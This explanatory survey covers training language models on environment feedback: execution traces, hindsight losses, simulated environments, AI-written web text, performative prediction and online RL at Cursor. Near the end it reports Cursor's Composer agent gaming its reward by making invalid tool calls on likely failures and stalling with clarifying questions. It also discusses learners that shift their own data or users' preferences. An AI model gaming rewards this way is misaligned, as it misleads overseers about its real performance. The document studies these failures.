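The Meta FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) used environment responses on a much larger scale in *CWM*. After general pretraining on 8 trillion tokens, their 32-billion-parameter Code World Model trained on another 5 trillion, and records of code execution were a central part of this second stage.

One kind of record is a trace, which lists the values of a program's variables after each line runs. For example, if a function sets y to 1 and then adds y × i to y for i = 0, 1 and 2, the trace lists y as 1, 1, 2 and 6. Ordinary code on the internet rarely includes these values, but a model has to work out each one to predict the trace. The team traced more than 120 million Python functions.

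The other kind is a log of an agent trying to fix faulty software. The team collected 3 million of these logs and kept the failed attempts, unlike the laboratories that published mainly their successes. The loss covered the agent's actions and the computer's replies, but because the replies were repetitive, the program randomly left out half of them.

Llama and Qwen models chose the actions in these logs, so the Code World Model didn't influence any of the replies. The replies are targets for it to predict, and they came from programs that ran. The three questions have the same answers for the pasted error message in the debugging thread, but the logs are much more complete than most threads.

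The Meta team tested the two kinds of record on versions with 8 billion parameters. All three versions below also trained on pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects.

| Training data | Predicting a program's output | Fixing real software faults |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent logs | 74.5% | 22.1% |

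The traces made the model far better at predicting what a program does, but no better at repairing one. The agent logs did improve repairs, but the loss covered both the agents' actions and the computer's replies, so the improvement may have come from predicting the replies or from imitating Llama and Qwen. The terminal experiment by Shrivastava and colleagues is better evidence on whether predicting replies helps, because its two training runs used the same kind of loss on the commands and differed only in the loss on the replies.

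### Predicting feedback and using it in hindsight

In October 2026, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, tested prediction together with a different way of learning from a reply. Their method uses no rewards or expert demonstrations. It minimises

loss = 0.2 × prediction loss + 1.0 × hindsight loss

The prediction loss is the ordinary loss on the reply, averaged over its tokens. The hindsight loss uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The teacher's weights are a slowly changing average of the student's. In the terminal example, the teacher is given the error message and then assigns probabilities to the tokens of the command, as if the command had not yet been written. The error message would probably make `cat scores.csv` less likely and `ls` more likely. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, although the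 student is given only the text from before the command.

Guo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on τ-bench Retail, a set of customer-service tasks. They counted a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded.

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 27.2% |
| Predicting replies only | 20.1% |
| Hindsight only | 29.4% |
| Both | 38.7% |
| Rewards for success | 33.3% |

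Adding prediction to hindsight raised the success rate by 9.3 points, and the combination did better than training on rewards. Prediction also improved the teacher. When the teacher could try an action, see the environment's response, then undo the action and choose again, it solved 46.7 percent of tasks with the prediction loss and 30.1 percent without it. Apparently a model that has learned how the environment responds can also make better use of the responses it sees.

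Training on prediction alone made the model worse than no training. On AppWorld, where the model completes tasks by writing code, its completion rate fell from 16.7 to 5.5 percent. More surprisingly, it barely learned to predict. On the retail tasks, its prediction accuracy, as judged by another language model against the real replies, rose only from 32 to 37 percent, compared with 73 percent after training with both losses.

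Guo and colleagues conclude that prediction and hindsight reinforce each other, which may be partly due to how they collected data. The current model gathers new interactions in every round, so a model that starts to act badly then trains on the replies to its bad actions. The accuracy test used the original model's actions, and such a model would train on fewer and fewer actions like those.

A smaller test, with one run per condition, took the replies to be predicted from different attempts than the ones used for hindsight. The model still solved 36.6 percent of the retail tasks, compared with 38.6 percent when both losses used the same attempts. Most of the benefit of prediction therefore seems to come from learning how the environment works in general.

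### Replies from programs and from other language models

In the retail tasks, the model gets replies from tools, which are ordinary programs it calls to look up orders, and from a customer played by another language model. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model tried to call `find_user_id_by_name_and_zip` and got a reply that the action was unknown, because the tool's real name has no "and" before "zip".

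The tool's reply and the simulated customer's reply are both consequences of the model's actions, since the model would have received a different reply if it had acted differently. But the tool's reply comes from running a program, while the customer's comes from what a language model has learned from text about how customers talk. If real customers lose patience in situations where the simulated ones stay polite, the model can't learn this from simulated customers, however long it practises on them.

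A language model can also simulate the terminal. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that trains a simulator to produce imagined interactions for an agent to learn from. One advantage is that an imagined command can't delete a real file. But the simulated output may be wrong. The Code World Model, for example, gives the right output for 87.7 percent of short test functions when it traces them line by line. If an agent relied on ten such outputs and the errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 27 percent of the time, and the agent would learn from the wrong outputs too.

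A simulation written as an ordinary program, such as ALFWorld, at least applies its rules consistently. But its programmers chose those rules, including that nothing happens when someone examines the desk, so Sutton's complaint that a simulator is a tiny world also applies to it.

### Choosing what to predict

Real replies contain a lot that no model could predict, such as random identification numbers, and the log loss pushes hardest on these tokens. Lu and colleagues replaced −ln p with 1 − p, which weakens the push on unlikely tokens, just as the reward for matching stored text did. The weaker push slowed learning in that case, but it is useful here because it reduces the effect of noise on training. Together with some other adjustments, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success on WebShop from 66.5 percent with rewards alone to 70.5 percent.

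In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that training a model to predict the environment's complete replies sometimes gives worse results than using rewards alone. They split each reply into sentences or blocks and train the model to predict only those that best help it predict its own next response. This removes irrelevant text, but may also remove text the model should have noticed. If the model wrongly ignores a warning, the warning does little to help predict its next response, so it will probably not become a training target.

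### Old data and unwanted outcomes

Zhang and colleagues collected their alternatives once, before training, so the data stayed the same as the model changed. In the terminal example, a trained model might begin with `ls` and find the file, while its data still consist largely of replies to `cat scores.csv`. Those replies remain accurate, because the command would still produce the same error. But the data lack replies to whatever the model does after it finds the file, much as the kart driver's laps lacked recoveries from the edge of the track.

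Shrivastava et al. and Guo et al. avoid most of this problem by collecting new interactions as the model changes, which requires running the environment throughout training. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, the Code World Model did choose its own actions, and the Meta team compromised by accepting attempts from slightly older versions of the model. They discarded any attempt whose latest tokens came from a version more than 100 training steps behind.

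Even fresh data don't indicate which outcomes people want. A model may predict perfectly that `rm scores.csv` will delete the file and still have no reason to avoid typing the command. In the studies where prediction helped, the preference came from another source, such as an expert's actions, a test at the end of the task, or a teacher that reconsidered the command in light of the user's request.

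Shrivastava and colleagues tried removing that other source by switching off the rewards for their best 8-billion-parameter model and training it for up to 100 more steps on the environment's replies alone. Success on tasks like the earlier ones rose by 3.8 points. On three other sets of tasks, after they removed attempts with invalid commands, success rose by 10.0 points on one, rose by 5.2 on another and fell by 3.9 on the third. These are the best results during the extra training, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. The model had also already been trained with rewards for 500 steps, and may have kept the preferences it learned then.

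Giving prediction too much weight can also spoil training that does include rewards. When the researchers raised the weight from 0.05 to 0.2, some models began to issue commands that produced predictable but useless output. The prediction loss takes each command as given, so it doesn't directly reward a model for choosing such commands. But the same parameters produce both the predictions and the commands, so large updates to improve the predictions can also change the commands.

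## Model outputs and user reactions that enter later training data

A model working in a terminal receives the result of a command almost at once, but the consequences of a released model's answers reach later training data more slowly, if at all. Suppose a chatbot tells a programmer to use `float` instead of `int`. She makes the change, the script prints 212.5, and she posts the exchange on a forum. If a developer later collects that page for pretraining, the next model will train on text that would have been different if the earlier model had given different advice. Once many people use language models, the training corpus therefore depends partly on what earlier models did.

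### Acting through text

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) approaches this through active inference, a theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, living things reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense, either by changing their predictions or by changing the world. Someone who expects to be warm and feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat.

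Kulveit and his co-authors argue that text models also act on the world. Their text appears on web pages, people carry out their plans, other software takes their output as input, and people learn ideas from them. What the models lack is a tight loop back to what they perceive. In 2023 developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and the effects of the previous one mostly didn't reach the new model's training. A model could read search results during a conversation, but this had no effect on later weights. The paper lists three ways to close the loop, from loosest to tightest:

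1. Developers train a new model on web text that includes the outputs of earlier models.
2. Developers fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
3. Developers update a model continuously, using its outputs and users' responses as the training signal.

A loop is tighter if it is faster, if successive models share more of their weights, and if interactions make up more of the training data.

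In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues see a deeper difference between living things and generative AI. An animal must control what it senses to stay alive, so it constantly tests its model of the world by intervening. They consider this essential to genuine understanding. They write in the article's highlights (reproduced in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning*, 2024) that purposive interaction gives living things a "sense of mattering". Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is mostly one of degree and may largely disappear as the feedback loop tightens.

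A shorter loop between a model's outputs and its training would bring consequences back sooner, but it wouldn't by itself supply the purpose that Pezzulo and colleagues have in mind. A squirrel that misjudges a branch falls, but if a chatbot gives bad advice and the complaint ends up in a corpus, training doesn't use the complaint to penalize the advice unless developers choose a signal that does so.

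### How much of the web AI has written

Three papers have measured AI-written text on the web using detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether AI wrote a text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for pretraining. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English pages from the Internet Archive.

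| Study | Pages | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published, mid-2025 | About 35% |

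New pages have a higher share because much of the web is older than chatbots. The figure of over a third is less certain than the others because only 10 to 15 percent of the pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center, where Bestvater's team works.

The gap between 10 and 33 percent is harder to explain, because both studies used the same archive and a detector called Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues added another detector for English pages, corrected for the detectors' estimated errors, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters. Such choices evidently make a large difference, so the share remains uncertain, though its upward trend is clearer. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

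A model's corpus may contain much less AI text than the web does, depending on which pages developers keep. The share of AI text was 27.5 percent on the sites with the fewest important links to them, 11.6 percent on the most central sites, and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov sites. Old text also remains available for training.

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33 percent more similar to each other in meaning than other pages. They found no significant evidence that factual accuracy had fallen as AI text spread. They think the amount of AI text makes model collapse, in which models get worse by training on the output of earlier models, a practical concern. It is still an open question whether collapse happens when the text comes from many different models.

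Most of this text reports no outcome, which matters more for learning from consequences. An AI-written article that recommends hot tea for a cough adds advice to the corpus but doesn't report whether the tea helped anyone. The programmer's forum post is more useful because it includes the 212.5. The text also often comes from another company's model, as with the answers from OpenAI's models in DeepSeek's pretraining data. A model trained on these answers learns from a record of another system's actions, much as it learns from records of people's actions.

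### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical account of predictions that influence their own targets. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on the predictions of a model with weights θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

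performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. They collect data from D(θ) while the current model is in use, then find new weights with the lowest loss on those data. Retraining differs from minimising the performative risk, as a simplified version of the paper's coin example shows. Suppose a model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the forecast influences the coin, so the true probability of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ.

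When θ is 0, the coin comes up heads 70 percent of the time, so the retrained model forecasts 0.70. That forecast raises the true probability to 0.74. The next model forecasts 0.74, which raises the probability to 0.748. With repeated retraining, the forecast and the true probability both converge to 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it.

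A forecast of 0.83 would have a lower loss, even though it would be wrong. It would raise the true probability only to 0.77, but a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and the average squared error would be 0.183 instead of 0.188. Retraining doesn't find this forecast because it takes the coin flips as given. The gradient of the performative risk has two parts:

average of [gradient of loss] + average of [loss × gradient of ln P(data)]

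Here P(data) is the probability of the data when the model is in use. The first part is how the loss changes with θ if the data stay the same, and the second is how it changes because the data change. At a forecast of 0.75, the first part is zero and the second is −0.1, so a higher forecast would reduce the loss. Retraining uses only the first part. The second has the same form as AlphaGo's self-play rule, with a loss in place of the result of the game. Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can be treated as a case of performative prediction.

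Pretraining on web text that earlier models have influenced is retraining in this sense. Within one run, the text is fixed, whether a person or a model wrote it. A new model can learn from the programmer's post that `float` works, just as it could from a thread with no chatbot in it. But no update makes the earlier model's advice more likely because it led to the 212.5. If the advice had failed and she had written "still crashes", training would have made both the bad advice and the complaint more likely in that context.

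Repeated retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the model's influence on the data is weak enough and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, but the loss of a large neural network is generally not convex. When the influence is stronger, retraining can alternate between different models forever. For example, if every forecast above one half makes the outcome 0 and every forecast below one half makes it 1, each new model will forecast the opposite of the last one and be wrong.

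### When learners exploited their influence

Retraining doesn't account for a model's influence on future data, but a small change in the training setup can make that influence affect what the model learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a learner causes in its own data. A learner has an incentive to cause such a shift if the shift would improve its performance, and the incentive is hidden if the learner doesn't act on it.

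In one test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first would be exactly 0 in the next round, so a bad prediction now would make the next round easier. Ordinary gradient descent didn't exploit this, because each update depended only on the errors in the current round.

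The next experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often came to predict more than 0.5, although the loss was the same as before. A learner that happened to predict a high number got an easier problem in the next round and scored better, so the training procedure was more likely to copy it.

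Another test used a game in which cooperating lowered the learner's immediate reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point. The learners were supposed to maximise only the immediate reward, so they should never have cooperated. Those trained with simple reinforcement learning behaved as intended, but population-based training again produced cooperation, most often with large populations and short intervals between rounds of copying.

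Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action, sometimes failed even without copying. In three of five runs, the learner went on cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were higher whichever action it took. Its estimate for cooperation therefore included the benefit of earlier cooperation. This is confounding again, and the hidden factor is the learner's tendency to repeat its actions.

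Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that when one learner gave something up, a different learner benefited. This nearly eliminated the problem in both tests, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender. In that simulation, seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and narrowed the audience faster, typically until only one type of user was left.

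These were toy problems in which the researchers had deliberately given the learners influence over their data. The results isolate the cause of the behavior but don't show how likely a language model is to behave this way. Kulveit and colleagues predict that closing the loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions. Krueger's results suggest that a closed loop isn't enough to cause this, and that training must also let later results affect which weights are kept. Gradient descent on collected text doesn't do that. Developers come closer when they compare models after release and build on the one that performs best, though they compare far fewer candidates than population-based training does.

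### Training on conversations

By 2026, several developers' policies allowed them to train on users' conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026), the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on conversations with users who haven't opted out. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let users of its consumer plans choose whether to allow training on their data, and extended data retention to five years for those who do. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) notes that users previously had to turn training on. GitHub made a similar change for individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, in April 2026. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports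 that the data include prompts, outputs and feedback, and that in internal tests, people accepted suggestions at a higher rate after GitHub trained on data from Microsoft employees.

The policies don't specify what the models learn to do with a conversation. Suppose a user asks about a cough, the chatbot recommends hot tea, and the user writes the next day that the cough is worse. A developer could train the next model to produce the chatbot's reply, which would be imitation of an earlier model. The developer could instead train it to predict the user's message, which is a consequence of the earlier model's advice, like the error message in the terminal. The developer could also turn "worse" into a low reward for the advice. Only this last option would count the bad result against the advice.

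### Cursor's autocomplete model

Cursor has come close to the continuous updating that Kulveit and colleagues described, and Javed accepted its updates as an inefficient kind of continual learning. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

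In their simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 60 percent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.35. With a 10 percent chance, the average is −0.15, so the model does better to show nothing. The model thus learns when not to make a suggestion, without a separate program to filter them. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

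Cursor uses the same training rule that AlphaGo used in self-play, but the reward comes from users' reactions to suggestions instead of the result of a game. Cursor records which suggestion prompted each reaction, so a training update can make that suggestion more or less likely. Web pretraining doesn't link outcomes to the outputs that led to them.

The rule gives the right gradient only if the suggestions come from the current model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions. In 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million in that time. Sutton's complaint that released models don't change when something unexpected happens hardly applies to this model, because its weights change several times a day.

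The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

### What users' approval measures

When a programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, the code looks right, but the programmer hasn't yet run it. Acceptance therefore reflects a judgment from reading the code rather than the result of running it. The model receives a reward of 0.75 for the accepted suggestion even if a bug in it appears three weeks later.

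Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. They use real users because the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than a computer. Training with simulated customers has the same difficulty. In a comparison between versions, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and the measure of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

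Checking whether an edit stays in the code is a better test than checking whether the programmer accepts it, because the programmer has had time to run it. This test still misses faults that nobody notices, such as security holes. GitHub has instead used a large reasoning model to score Copilot's edit suggestions during training, according to its blog. This avoids waiting for users, but the score then depends on that model's predictions, as it does with a reward model.

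Composer also learned to get better rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which a tool call, such as a command to read a file, was invalid. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the rewards in both cases.

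Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will notice them. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. This is probably true of broken tool calls, but it is less reassuring when the users themselves change. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system trained on human feedback can improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. If programmers got used to accepting code without reading it, acceptance would rise while the code stayed the same or got worse. Rewarding each suggestion separately gives the model little credit for encouraging that habit, but a company that chose between versions by their acceptance rates over several months could unintentionally select versions that encourage it.
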